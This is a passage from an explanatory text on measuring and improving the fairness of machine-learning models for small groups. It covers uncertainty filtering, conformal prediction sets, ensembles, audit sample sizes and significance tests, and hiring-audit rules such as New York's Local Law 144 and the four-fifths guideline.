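Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, asked whether models trained to be fairer also have useful uncertainty estimates. They compared a baseline trained on all the data, a model trained on equal numbers from each group, and a model trained with the worst-group method that Jones and colleagues used. They then filtered out more and more of the uncertain cases. These are the results for classifying skin lesions, with patients grouped by age:

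| Model | Accuracy, 60 and over | Accuracy, under 60 | Gap in points | Gap as filtering increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.7% | 76.8% | 1.9 | Shrinks |
| Balanced | 77.3% | 76.7% | 0.6 | Grows |
| Worst-group | 79.6% | 78.4% | 1.2 | Grows slightly |

The balanced model has the smallest gap when it decides every case, but this advantage shrinks when a doctor takes over the uncertain ones. A likely reason is that balancing cut the training set from 18,850 images to 8,332. Images of squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, fell from 522 to 104. The baseline recognized this cancer in 20 of 24 older patients and 13 of 24 younger ones, while the balanced model recognized it in only 4 of the older patients and 5 of the younger ones. The gap for this cancer fell from 29 points to 4 because the balanced model missed most cases in both groups. Worst-group training changes the groups'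 weights but keeps every image, which may be why it did not cause a similar loss.

Balancing had similar drawbacks in the other two tasks. For outlining brain tumours, Mehta and colleagues grouped patients by tumour size, and balancing left only 60 of the 198 training scans. It narrowed the gap between the groups' whole-tumour scores from 3.4 points to 1.1, but it also lowered both groups' scores, and the gap widened again with filtering. For predicting scores on two tests used in Alzheimer's disease, balancing made the predictions worse for both age groups. Worst-group training gave the smallest errors on this task, and its gap between the age groups shrank with filtering.

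The differences in the skin-lesion results are small. With 1,985 test images per age group, the standard error of a gap is about 1.3 points, so even the baseline's gap of 1.9 points could be due to chance. Worst-group training did not always help. When Mehta and colleagues grouped the skin patients by sex, it lowered accuracy for both sexes from the baseline's 83.0% to about 80.6%.

### Lists of possible answers

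*Conformal prediction* turns any model's output into a list that contains the right answer at a chosen rate, called the *coverage*. To get 90% coverage, a hospital might take 99 diagnosed patients whom it did not use for training. The hospital gives each patient a score, for instance one minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis, and finds the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the list for a new patient includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. As long as new patients come from the same population, the lists contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time on average, even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces longer lists.

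This guarantee does not apply to each group separately. If 95% of the patients are men, the lists could contain the right diagnosis for 91% of men and 71% of women and still reach 90% overall. The usual remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each group, which gives *equalized coverage*. This is difficult for small groups. With 20 women to set the threshold, coverage for women would vary between samples, with a standard deviation of about six percentage points. With eight women, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the list has to include every diagnosis.

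Equalized coverage can also make the lists less fair in practice. Groups that the model predicts poorly need longer lists to reach 90%, and longer lists are less helpful. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran randomized trials in which people classified examples with or without such lists. The lists raised people's accuracy more on some groups of examples than on others, and this gap was larger with equalized coverage than with a single threshold for everyone. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equalizing the average length of the lists across groups.

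*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to more data sets by using language models in place of people, after checking that the models reproduced the main result of the human trials. Equal list lengths were associated with more equal benefits, while equalized coverage often made the benefits less equal. The paper favours setting a separate threshold for each cluster of similarly difficult labels, using pooled data from all demographic groups. This avoids basing a threshold on only a few people in a small group.

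Equal length is not enough, though. A developer could achieve it by padding the better-served group's lists with unlikely diagnoses, which would be levelling down. Shortening the other group's lists would make them miss the right diagnosis more often. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) uses results from information theory to explain when long lists may be unavoidable. If a group's scans are too blurred to distinguish two diseases, a list that reflects this uncertainty has to include both.

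Lists can also determine which cases go to a person. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Tasar (2025) in which the model decides a case only when its list has a single entry, and a person decides the rest. The *deferral gap* is Tasar's term for the difference between groups in the share of cases that go to a person. In the lending example, where deferral depends on confidence instead of lists, the gap is 20 points.

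### Disagreement between equally good models

If two models are each wrong about 10% of a group, they can disagree about up to 20% of its members. If they are each wrong about 30% of a smaller group, they can disagree about up to 60% of it. The outcome for these people depends on which model the developer happened to choose. Researchers call this disagreement *predictive multiplicity*. *FAIR-Ensemble* (Ko, D'souza and colleagues, 2023) found that networks with the same design and training data disagreed much more often about the kinds of image they classified worst.

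Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity in clinical AI*, proposes an index for finding patients who may be especially exposed to this problem:

V = 0.25·D + 0.25·S + 0.5·D·S.

D measures disagreement between two models and equals the difference between their AUCs in the subgroup, divided by 0.30. A model's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. S measures severity and equals 1 − e^(−3π), where π is the subgroup's death rate. A subgroup has high priority if V is reliably above 0.25 and the difference in AUC is reliably above 0.05.

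Adu Bonsu trained a random forest and a logistic regression on records of 39,046 intensive-care admissions and compared their predictions of death in hospital across 158 subgroups. The difference in AUC was reliably above 0.05 in nine subgroups, eight of them patients with heart diagnoses. No subgroup met the full rule. Heart patients aged 80 and over had the highest V, 0.307, but there were only 581 of them and the 95% confidence interval was 0.218 to 0.397. Of the nine subgroups, only the broad group of 3,386 heart patients, with a V of 0.193, was large enough for a dependable result.

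The study does not really test disagreement between equally good models. The random forest had an overall AUC of 0.802 and the logistic regression 0.753, a difference well above the limit of 0.02 that Adu Bonsu set in advance. A model made of gradient-boosted decision trees had an AUC of 0.791 and would have met the limit if paired with the random forest. When Adu Bonsu compared every pair among five models, 67 subgroups had at least one difference above 0.05, so the result depends heavily on the models chosen.

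The index also measures something narrower than arbitrariness. Two models can have the same AUC in a subgroup but rank different patients wrongly, and V would not show this. A subgroup in which half the patients die would have a V of 0.194, about the same as that of the heart patients, even if the models agreed perfectly. The full rule avoids this mistake because it also requires a difference in AUC, but a ranking by V alone does not. The ranking was also unstable. Its correlation with the differences in AUC in a separate sample was only 0.03, which Adu Bonsu acknowledges as an important limitation.

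### Combining models

A developer can average the predictions of several equally good models instead of choosing one model. The average has less variance than a single model's prediction, so averaging should help most where the models disagree most.

Ko and colleagues' results fit this expectation. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, they combined 20 networks of a common design. Accuracy rose from 50.7% to 58.3% on the ten worst categories and from 92.4% to 93.5% on the ten best. Average accuracy over all categories levelled off after four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst categories kept improving. In a collection of celebrity photographs with few blond men, accuracy for that group rose from 9.4% to 21.8%.

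Ko and colleagues express the gains relative to the original accuracy, which makes the contrast look larger than it is. In the CIFAR-100 example, the ensemble removed about 15% of the errors in both the worst and the best categories. The worst categories gained more percentage points of accuracy because they had more errors to remove. Most of the groups were categories of image, such as kinds of animal, rather than groups of people.

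*The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results for demographic groups. The researchers trained networks to judge from photographs whether a person was 40 or older. Combining ten networks raised accuracy by 2.2 points but widened the gap in true positive rates between men and women by 1.7 points. The rate rose for men, for whom it was already higher, and hardly changed for women. Women still benefited, because the ensemble mistook fewer younger women for older ones. The gap narrowed on some other tasks, and the changes on chest X-rays were all below one point.

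To find out why an ensemble can help one group more than another, Schweighofer and colleagues built an artificial task of telling T-shirts from other shirts. Each example in one group showed the same photograph twice, and each example in the other showed two different photographs of the same type of garment. Networks could learn to rely on either photograph in the second group, so their predictions differed more for that group, and only that group gained noticeably from the ensemble.

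This explanation also reconciles the two studies. An ensemble helps where its members disagree, so it narrows the gap if the members disagree most about the worse-served group and can widen it if they disagree most about the better-served one. Schweighofer and colleagues found that setting a separate decision threshold for each group could undo the widening without losing accuracy, but this requires knowing each person's group and having enough held-out data from each group to choose the thresholds.

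*OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2026) gives a condition under which an ensemble that decides by majority vote has a true positive rate for a group at least as high as its average member's. The condition is that, for every majority size, the majority is right more often than wrong in the group's positive cases decided by a majority of that size or smaller. The ensemble then also meets any minimum rate that all its members meet. The gap between groups can still grow, because one group may gain more than another.

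If the members make independent errors, the condition holds when each finds more than half of the group's positives. For example, a majority vote of 21 members would find about 83% of the positives if each member found 60%, but about 17% if each found 40%. Real networks tend to make the same errors, which weakens both effects. An ensemble can also help without meeting the condition, as the result for blond men shows, although Ko and colleagues averaged predictions instead of counting votes.

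Rystrøm and colleagues use this result to design ensembles for small data sets. They train each member on a different part of the data, then adjust it on the rest until it meets a minimum true positive rate in every group. They tested 21-member ensembles on skin photographs with as few as 60 positive cases in the smallest group. The best achievable accuracy, averaged over required minimum rates from 50% to 100%, was 67.7%, compared with 57.0% for an ordinary ensemble and 51.3% for a single network. On eye scans for glaucoma, an ordinary ensemble with separate thresholds still had a gap of more than 11 points in true positive rates between racial groups, while the new method could keep the gap below 4 points.

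A small group still makes the minimum rate hard to verify. Suppose the adjustment data and the test data each contain 30 positive cases from the group. By the paper's formula, an ensemble member then has to detect about 71% of the cases in the adjustment data for the developer to be 95% confident that it will detect at least half of those in the test data.

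## Auditing a model when some groups have few test cases

An auditor counts a model's mistakes on a sample of people to estimate its error rates among everyone the model will be used on. If the sample includes few people from a group, the estimate for that group can be far too high or too low, even if the training data included plenty of them. With so few test cases, the auditor may be unable to show that the model is excellent for that group when it is.

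### Sampling error

Suppose a hospital tests its model on 100 women who have a tumour, and the model finds 80 of the tumours. The measured true positive rate is 80%. The *standard error*, roughly the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

or four percentage points. A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, here from about 72% to 88%. If auditors repeated the test on many new samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. With 2,000 women who have a tumour, the interval would run from 78.2% to 81.8%. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many cases.

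Only women with a tumour help to measure this rate. If 10% of the women scanned have one, the hospital needs to scan 1,000 women to get 100 positive cases.

The uncertainty in a fairness gap comes from the sampling error in both groups' rates. The gap's standard error is the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared standard errors. With 100 positive cases among women and 2,000 among men, it is √(0.040² + 0.009²) = 0.041, only slightly more than the 0.040 for women alone. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, so testing the model on another 10,000 men would barely reduce it. An auditor with money for more test cases should spend it on cases from women, even if the test set then no longer matches the population.

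### The smallest gap that a test can find

Auditors usually call a gap *statistically significant* if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. When there is no true gap, this happens about 5% of the time. The *power* of a test is the chance that it finds a true gap of a given size, and the *minimum detectable effect* is the gap that it would find with a chosen power, usually 80%. For two groups with n positive cases each and true positive rates near p,

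minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for significance, and 0.84, for 80% power. The table uses p = 0.8.

| Positive cases per group | People per group if 10% are positive | 95% interval for one group's rate | Minimum detectable effect | Chance of finding a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | ±17.5 points | 35 points | 7% |
| 100 | 1,000 | ±7.8 points | 16 points | 14% |
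| 500 | 5,000 | ±3.5 points | 7 points | 51% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | ±2.5 points | 5 points | 80% |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | ±1.8 points | 3.5 points | 98% |

With 20 positive cases per group, an audit is hardly more likely to report a gap when the true gap is five points than when there is none.

An audit with few test cases from one group tends to either miss a real gap or overstate it. For example, a test set with the proportions of the hospital's archive might have 9,500 men and 500 women, including 950 men and 50 women with a tumour. The standard error of the gap would be 5.8 points, so the audit would miss a true five-point gap about six times in seven. A measured gap would have to exceed 11 points to be significant, so if the audit did find the gap, it would overstate it.

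The raw gap between the best-served and worst-served group tends to grow when an auditor adds groups or tests fewer cases from each, even if the model performs equally well for every group. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of exactly 80% in five groups, and an auditor tests it on 100 positive cases from each. Some groups will score above 80% and some below by chance, and the expected difference between the highest and lowest scores is about nine percentage points. With ten groups it is about 12 points, and with five groups of 2,000 positive cases each it is about two.

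Significance tests have a similar problem. An auditor who tests 78 groups at the 5% level should expect about four false alarms even if no group has a true gap. Auditors usually require stronger evidence for each group as the number of tests grows. For example, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, but it also makes real gaps in small groups harder to find.

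### A clinical audit with 78 groups

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, built an audit procedure for clinical risk models and tested it on synthetic patients, so they knew which gaps were real. Their results are evidence about the procedure, not about actual patients. They generated cohorts of 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and grouped them by 15 characteristics, such as income, insurance and race, and by three combinations of characteristics.

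Dividing cohorts of 12,000 produced 78 groups with a median of only 308 test patients. Fifty-four groups had fewer than 500, and the smallest, uninsured black patients, had 30. Roy and colleagues calculate that detecting a five-point gap with 80% power takes about 8,000 patients per group, more than any group had.

That figure is slightly too low. The paper's table gives a power of 73% at 8,000 patients and 88% at 12,000, so 80% power would take roughly 9,500. The table also lists a minimum detectable effect of 1.6 points at 8,000 patients. That can't be for the same test as the 73% power, because a test that usually detects a 1.6-point gap would almost always detect a 5-point gap. The minimum detectable effect seems to be calculated from all 8,000 patients, and the power from only a fraction of them, presumably the positive cases. The power column is the better guide because the true positive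 rate depends only on positive cases.

In their main analysis, Roy and colleagues based the minimum detectable effect for each characteristic on the positive cases in its smallest group. They measured the fairness gap as the largest difference between any two groups in either true positive rate or false positive rate.

| Characteristic | Average gap | Positive cases in smallest group | Minimum detectable effect | Diseases with a significant gap |
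|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 51 points | 39 | 29 points | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27 points | 9 | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 points | 123 | 16 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 points | 30 | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 points | 149 | 15 points | 0 of 16 |

The gap was larger for race than for food security, but it was significant for fewer diseases because one racial group had only about nine positive cases. Across all 15 characteristics, gap size had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the number of diseases for which the gap was significant. Dividing each gap by its minimum detectable effect raised the correlation to 0.78.

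Roy and colleagues call a characteristic underpowered if its measured gap is below its minimum detectable effect. This rule is too strict because the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors, while a measured gap is significant at 1.96, or 70% of that effect. Under their rule, 12 of the 15 characteristics are underpowered, yet seven of those 12 had significant gaps for all 16 diseases. Two of the seven had measured gaps below even 70% of the minimum detectable effect, perhaps because the significance tests pooled three separately generated cohorts.

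The largest gaps appeared when characteristics were combined. The average gap for race combined with insurance was 70 points, but the smallest group had only about three positive cases, so the minimum detectable effect was 102 points, which is larger than any possible gap. Roy and colleagues reported these gaps without testing them and did not present them as findings.

### Rates calculated from a handful of people

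If a group has only five positive test cases, its measured true positive rate can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. If the true rate is 90%, the closest possible results are 80% and 100%, each off by ten points. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) studies how such coarse steps distort fairness measures. Most of these measures are calculated from the numbers of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. Five people can be divided among these four categories in only 56 ways, and a hundred people in 176,851. In a small group, adding one person can therefore change which scores are possible and how likely each one is.

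A group with no positive cases has no true positive rate, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. If 10% of people are positive, about 12% of samples of 20 people will contain no positive cases. Software often avoids dividing by zero by adding the same tiny number to every count, which turns the missing rate into 50%. If the group's true rate is 80%, the average reported rate across all samples of that size is then about 76%, which is about four points lower than for a large group with the same true rate. An auditor should instead report the rate as missing when a group has no positive cases.

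Briscoe and colleagues call the general effect "sample-size-induced bias", though they acknowledge that they don't mean bias in the classical sense. The term is slightly misleading for the simplest measures, because a group's measured accuracy is right on average at any sample size, and so is its true positive rate among samples with at least one positive case. These measures just vary more in small samples. Other measures are off on average. The absolute size of a gap can't be negative, so when the groups are equal, chance can only push it above zero. If two groups each have 100 positive cases and an underlying true positive rate of 80%, the measured absolute gap averages 4.5 points.

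Briscoe and colleagues propose the MATCH test for judging a small group's score. It calculates the probability that a group of the same size would score that low or lower if the model had the same error rates for it as for a reference group. For example, if a model is correct for 80% of the reference group but only six of the ten people in the small group, the binomial distribution gives a 12% chance of a score that low or lower. The 20-point shortfall is therefore weak evidence that the model is less accurate for the small group. In a group of 100 people, the same shortfall would almost never happen by chance. The test treats the reference group's error rates as exact, which is reasonable only if that group is large.

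Their correction, *cross-prior smoothing*, mixes the small group's results with those of the reference group:

smoothed share = (count + λ × reference share) / (n + λ),

where n is the size of the small group and λ is a number that the auditor chooses, typically 5, 10 or 20. With λ = 10, the formula in effect adds ten imaginary people whose results match the reference group's. For example, take a group of 20 people with four positive cases, of which the model finds two, and a reference group in which 20% of people are positive and the model finds 80% of them. The ten imaginary people include two positives, of whom the model finds 1.6. The smoothed true positive rate is 3.6/6 = 60%, compared with 50% before smoothing.

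To test smoothing, Briscoe and colleagues drew small samples from larger groups in COMPAS and US census data and compared each sample's score with the whole group's score. They drew a million samples for every size from 5 to 150. Smoothing reduced the average squared error for every measure and group tested, although a λ of 40 or more tended to do worse than a λ of 10.

These results are good evidence that smoothing gives better estimates, but an audit is meant to find gaps between groups, and smoothing shrinks them by pulling a group's estimate towards the reference group. In the example, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 20. If 50% is the group's true rate, smoothing hides a third of the gap, and it hides more in smaller groups. Briscoe and colleagues defend the method by showing that the four shares for black defendants in COMPAS differ from everyone else's by at most 11 points, while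 assuming four equal shares would be off by up to 28. This shows only that the reference group is a better guess than an arbitrary one, and a difference of 11 points may be what an auditor is looking for.

### Tests that adapt to group size

Many audits compare each gap with a fixed limit, such as ten points, regardless of how many people are behind it. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, replace the limit with a test whose demands depend on the data. Their main measure is demographic parity, the difference between a group's approval rate and everyone else's. The test has four steps:

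1. Count approvals and denials in the group and among everyone else.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, calculate an ordinary confidence interval for the gap, known as a *Wald interval*.
3. If any count is below 30, calculate a Bayesian interval instead. Add one to each of the four counts, have a computer draw thousands of plausible pairs of approval rates given these counts, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.
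4. Flag the group if the interval excludes zero.

Suppose a lender denies six of the ten applicants in a small group and 30% of several thousand others. The group has only four approvals, so the Bayesian interval applies. Adding one to each count gives plausible denial rates from about 31% to 83%, all above 30%, so the test flags the group. If the lender denied 40% of the others, the test would flag the group only if at least eight of its ten applicants were denied. At 50%, the threshold would be nine.

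The ordinary interval fails in small groups because it estimates the uncertainty from the measured rate. If a lender denies both members of a group of two, the measured approval rate is 0%, and the standard error is √(0 × 1 / 2) = 0, as though the auditor knew the rate exactly. Adding one to each count prevents this. The exact choice of 30 as the cutoff matters little in practice. Across 20 random splits of one census data set, the total number of flagged groups was 1,159 with a cutoff of 1 and between 1,096 and 1,098 with every cutoff tested from 10 to 1,000.

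The Bayesian intervals are calibrated only on average over many possible true rates, although Ferrara and colleagues describe them as well calibrated even for small groups. If the small group's true denial rate in the example is also 30%, the lender will deny six or more of the group's ten members 4.7% of the time and none of them 2.8% of the time. The test flags the group in both cases, so it raises a false alarm about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

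Some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. If a lender denies 90% of applicants, the strongest possible evidence that it disadvantages a group is that it denied every member. If the group faced the same 90% denial rate as everyone else, the chance that 35 members would all be denied is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%, which is the usual significance threshold for a one-sided test. Ferrara and colleagues therefore find that a group needs at least 35 members before the test can show a disadvantage. When the lender denies half of all applicants, five or six members can be enough. When it denies 99%, the minimum is about 370. The minimum group size is therefore highest for jobs, loans and treatments that few people receive.

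The true positive rate uses only the positive cases, so its intervals are wider. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) measures how quickly a real gap becomes detectable as group size increases. It generates data in which a model should find 85% of positive cases in a very large reference group and 70% in several small ones, trains models on the data, and tests each small group for a significant gap. It repeats this ten times, with six small groups of each size.

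| Positive cases in the small group | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of groups with a significant gap | 9% | 23% | 27% | 52% | 58% | 85% | 95% |

All of these groups had the same planted gap of 15 points. In a related experiment, the test also found a significant gap in 7% of the groups that had none, so at five positive cases it could barely distinguish groups with a gap from groups without one. With 30 positive cases, the number at which many people start to trust a statistic, the test still had only an even chance of detecting the gap.

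The paper also proposes a score called *significant excess*, the distance from zero to the nearest end of the interval. A gap of 15 points with an interval from 5 to 25 has an excess of 5, and the same gap with an interval from −2 to 32 has an excess of zero. A model's score is the average excess over all groups. Unlike a yes-or-no test, it distinguishes a slight violation from a severe one. Its serious drawback is that a smaller test set widens the intervals and so makes the model look fairer. In a German credit data set with 500 test cases and about 31 groups, an average of only 0.3 groups had a significant gap in true positive rates. This low number may be due more to the small test set than to the fairness of the model. The paper recommends publishing the raw gaps, intervals, group sizes and minimum detectable effects next to the score.

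Ignoring uncertainty can also do harm, particularly when a developer trains a model to reduce every measured gap. For groups with about six positive cases, a penalty on all gaps reduced the average gap by 9 points on the training data but by only 3.7 points on new data, because the model had mostly fitted noise. A penalty aimed at gaps with statistical support reduced the average gap by 9.8 points on the training data and 7.1 points on new data, with a similar loss in overall performance. According to the same paper, this method applies little of the penalty when a small group has a real gap but too little data to confirm it.

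### Bootstrapping, shrinkage and pooling

*Bootstrapping* is a popular way to get an interval without a formula. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the test data, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculates the gap. The auditor repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. Ferrara and colleagues compared bootstrapping with the other two methods on census data, measuring how much less often a model predicted high earnings for a group than for everyone else.

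| Group | People | Wald interval | Bootstrap interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −20.3 to 7.3 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.8 to −11.8 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −13.0 to −9.8 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

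The three methods nearly agree for the two larger groups. For the two girls, bootstrapping repeats the error of the Wald interval. The model evidently predicted low earnings for both, so every new sample drawn from them also contains only predictions of low earnings. Bootstrapping is useful for large groups and complicated measures, but resampling the same two girls can't show how the model would treat others.

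The Bayesian interval is the only one of the three that reflects how little can be learned from two people, but it still depends on the starting assumption. Adding one high earner and one low earner to a group of two moves its estimated rate from 0% to 25%, compared with about 20% among everyone else. The middle of the interval is therefore a gap in the girls' favour, although the model predicted low earnings for both. With two versions of a starting assumption based on the training data, the interval ran from −24.0 to 1.4 points and from −19.5 to 0.0. The auditor's assumptions largely determine the result for a group this small, but hardly affect it for the group of 210.

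Cross-prior smoothing is an example of *shrinkage*, which moves a small group's estimate towards some other value. The flat assumption of Ferrara and colleagues moves it towards 50%, and cross-prior smoothing moves it towards the reference group. A *hierarchical model* moves it towards the average of many groups and uses the data to decide how far. Suppose true positive rates average 80% and differ between groups with a standard deviation of 5 points. A group's own result then has a weight of

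5² / (5² + its standard error²).

With 100 positive cases, the standard error is 4 points and the weight on the group's measured rate is 61%. With ten, the standard error is 12.6 points and the weight is 14%, so a measured rate of 60% becomes an estimate of about 77%. Across many groups, these estimates are more accurate than the raw rates and help an auditor decide which groups to investigate first. But they are too optimistic for a group on which the model performs unusually badly, so an auditor shouldn't use them alone to clear a model.

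*Pooling* combines several small groups into a larger one. Two groups with 50 positive cases each become one group with 100, and the standard error falls by almost a third. But if the model finds 90% of cases in the first group and 60% in the second, the pooled rate is 75%. Compared with a large group whose rate is 80%, the pooled group is only five points behind, while the second small group is 20 points behind. Pooling test data for the same group from several years or hospitals avoids this problem, provided that the model and the patients are similar enough to combine.

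Another way to deal with small groups is to multiply each gap by the group's share of the population. Ferrara and colleagues object that this makes small groups nearly invisible. A 40-point gap in a group that makes up 1% of the population would count as 0.4 points, less than the 0.5 points for a 1-point gap in a group that makes up half.

### Verdicts near the limit

Ferrara and colleagues split the COMPAS data into training and test sets in 20 random ways. For one small group, the gap exceeded a fixed limit of ten points in roughly half of the splits, while their significance test found no violation in any. For a large group in the census data, the test found a significant gap that did not exceed the limit. Neither result is wrong, because the limit shows whether the measured gap is large and the test shows whether it could be due to chance.

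An audit's verdict can also change when the model and the test cases stay the same. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, varied only the numerical settings used to run fixed models, such as how many digits the computer kept in each calculation. They used data on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmissions, and their fairness limits included a maximum gap of five points.

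Changing the arithmetic alone altered some individual decisions but none of the audit verdicts in the tests planned beforehand. It pushed a gap over the limit in only one case, when Zhang and Chu weighted the people to match the population and the gap rose from 4.999 points to 5.01. The compressed number formats that companies often use to run models more cheaply had a larger effect, changing 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose confidence interval contained the limit and none of the other 43. Zhang and Chu made this comparison after seeing the results. For a larger language model, they fixed the analysis in advance and found a similar pattern, with changes in two of five uncertain verdicts and none of 15 clear ones.

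Both of those changes came from one employment task. A compressed version of the model selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and the difference in selection rates between men and women fell from 5.7 points to 4.2, so the compressed version passed an audit that the original had failed. When Zhang and Chu adjusted the compressed version to select as many people as the original, it failed demographic parity again. They don't claim that compression made the model fairer. Their results are a good reason to report the interval along with the verdict, because a pass at 4.2 points with an interval that includes 5 is not much different from a fail at 5.7.

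Repeated audits face the same difficulty. Roy and colleagues tested a monitor that calculated the gap for successive batches of 1,200 synthetic patients and raised an alarm when it had risen enough. At one setting, it detected 40 of 48 planted changes and produced 27 false alarms. They had generated the patients with three random seeds, and all 27 false alarms came from one seed, while seven of the eight missed changes came from another. A hospital that sets the alarm level using its own early data may get a monitor that almost never misses a change or one that often does, depending on how noisy those data happened to be.

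### Official rules about small groups

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring and promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. For each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Employers must publish the results, but the law sets no passing score.

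The city's rules allow the auditor to leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the omission and still publish the category's number of applicants and selection rate. The aim is reasonable, but a group's share of the data is the wrong basis for the cutoff, because precision depends on the number of people in the group. An auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 among 100,000 applicants, even though a selection rate of, say, 20% would be accurate to within two points. The auditor would have to include a group of four among 200 applicants, because four is exactly 2%. A minimum group size or a required confidence interval would work better.

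The best-known limit is the *four-fifths* guideline, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Ferrara and colleagues treat this as a difference of 20 percentage points, but it is a ratio. For example, selection rates of 10% and 7% differ by only three percentage points, but the lower rate is 70% of the higher one and so falls below the limit.

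Chance alone can easily push a small group's selection rate below four-fifths of a larger group's. Suppose an employer selects 20% of a very large group and has the same underlying selection rate for a smaller one. The ratio of the smaller group's observed rate to the larger group's will fall below four-fifths about 41% of the time if the smaller group has 20 applicants, 19% if it has 50, and 1% if it has 500. When several groups are small, comparing every group with the one that has the highest rate makes low ratios even more likely, because the highest rate is then likely to be partly luck.

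Under the Guidelines, a difference larger than the 80% rule allows may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. A smaller difference may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. People who quote only the 80% figure leave out the exception for small numbers. Federal enforcement has also weakened since an executive order in April 2025 directed agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, meaning rules that harm a group without any intent to discriminate. Job applicants can still bring such cases themselves under a civil rights statute, which the order could not repeal.

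### Why "no significant gap" does not mean "fair"

The age groups in the synthetic clinical data differed by 11 points, but the difference was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. Summarizing this as "no age bias found" would be misleading, because with a minimum detectable effect of 33 points, the audit would probably have missed a 20-point gap as well. The data also don't show that the 11-point gap was real. As Roy and colleagues point out, a nonsignificant result could come from a model with no gap or from a test set with too few patients.

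An auditor who wants to show that a model is fair enough needs evidence that the gap between groups is small, not just a lack of evidence that it is large. The auditor first chooses the largest acceptable gap, say five points. The model passes if the whole confidence interval lies between −5 and 5, and fails if the whole interval lies outside that range. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. A gap of 1 ± 2 points is therefore a pass, 9 ± 3 is a fail, and 1 ± 12 is inconclusive. In a standard significance test, neither the 1 ± 2 gap nor the 1 ± 12 gap would be statistically significant, so the test would not distinguish the pass from the inconclusive result.

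This approach, known as *equivalence testing*, requires even more data. Suppose two groups have exactly the same true positive rate of 80%. To have an 80% chance that the 95% interval fits between −5 and 5 points, an auditor needs about 1,350 positive cases from each group. With 100 from each, the interval is about 22 points wide, so the model can't pass no matter how good it is. Equivalence testing also gives developers who want a clean result a reason to collect more data, whereas they benefit from a small test set under the usual test.

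Many small groups will never have enough data. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating these groups as unresolved and using other kinds of evidence, such as which features the model uses, how group membership could affect the outcome, and how the organization makes its decisions. For example, a hospital with scans of only a dozen women from one group can still check whether its scanner produces usable images of them.

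Such checks can also give false reassurance. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic that alters suspect features and measures how much the predictions change. It correctly identified the cause of the gap in all 144 controlled cases. When they planted a problem in the model but had the diagnostic alter the wrong features, it reported no material disparity in 36 of 48 cases and gave faulty labels as the cause in the other 12.

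## What each way of rebalancing changes

A developer who finds that a model performs badly on a small group can collect more examples from that group, drop examples from the larger group, repeat the small group's examples, give them more weight, train on the loss of whichever group is doing worst, or add artificial examples. Several of these methods can produce the same balance between the groups, but most of them add no new information about the small group.

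### Four training sets for one pay model

Suppose the earlier pay model, with 9,900 people from one group and 100 from another, now has 50 features instead of ten, and everything else stays the same. The error in the baseline of a group of n_g people still adds 1/n_g to its expected squared error. The errors in the shared slopes add

k/(n − k − 1),

where k is the number of features and n is the total number of people. When n is large, this is practically the same as the k/n used earlier.

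| Training set | Distinct people | Smaller group's weight | Error from slopes | Total added error, larger group | Total added error, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9,900 and 100 | 1% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| With 9,800 more people from the smaller group | 9,900 and 9,900 | 50% | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
| Without 9,800 people from the larger group | 100 and 100 | 50% | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
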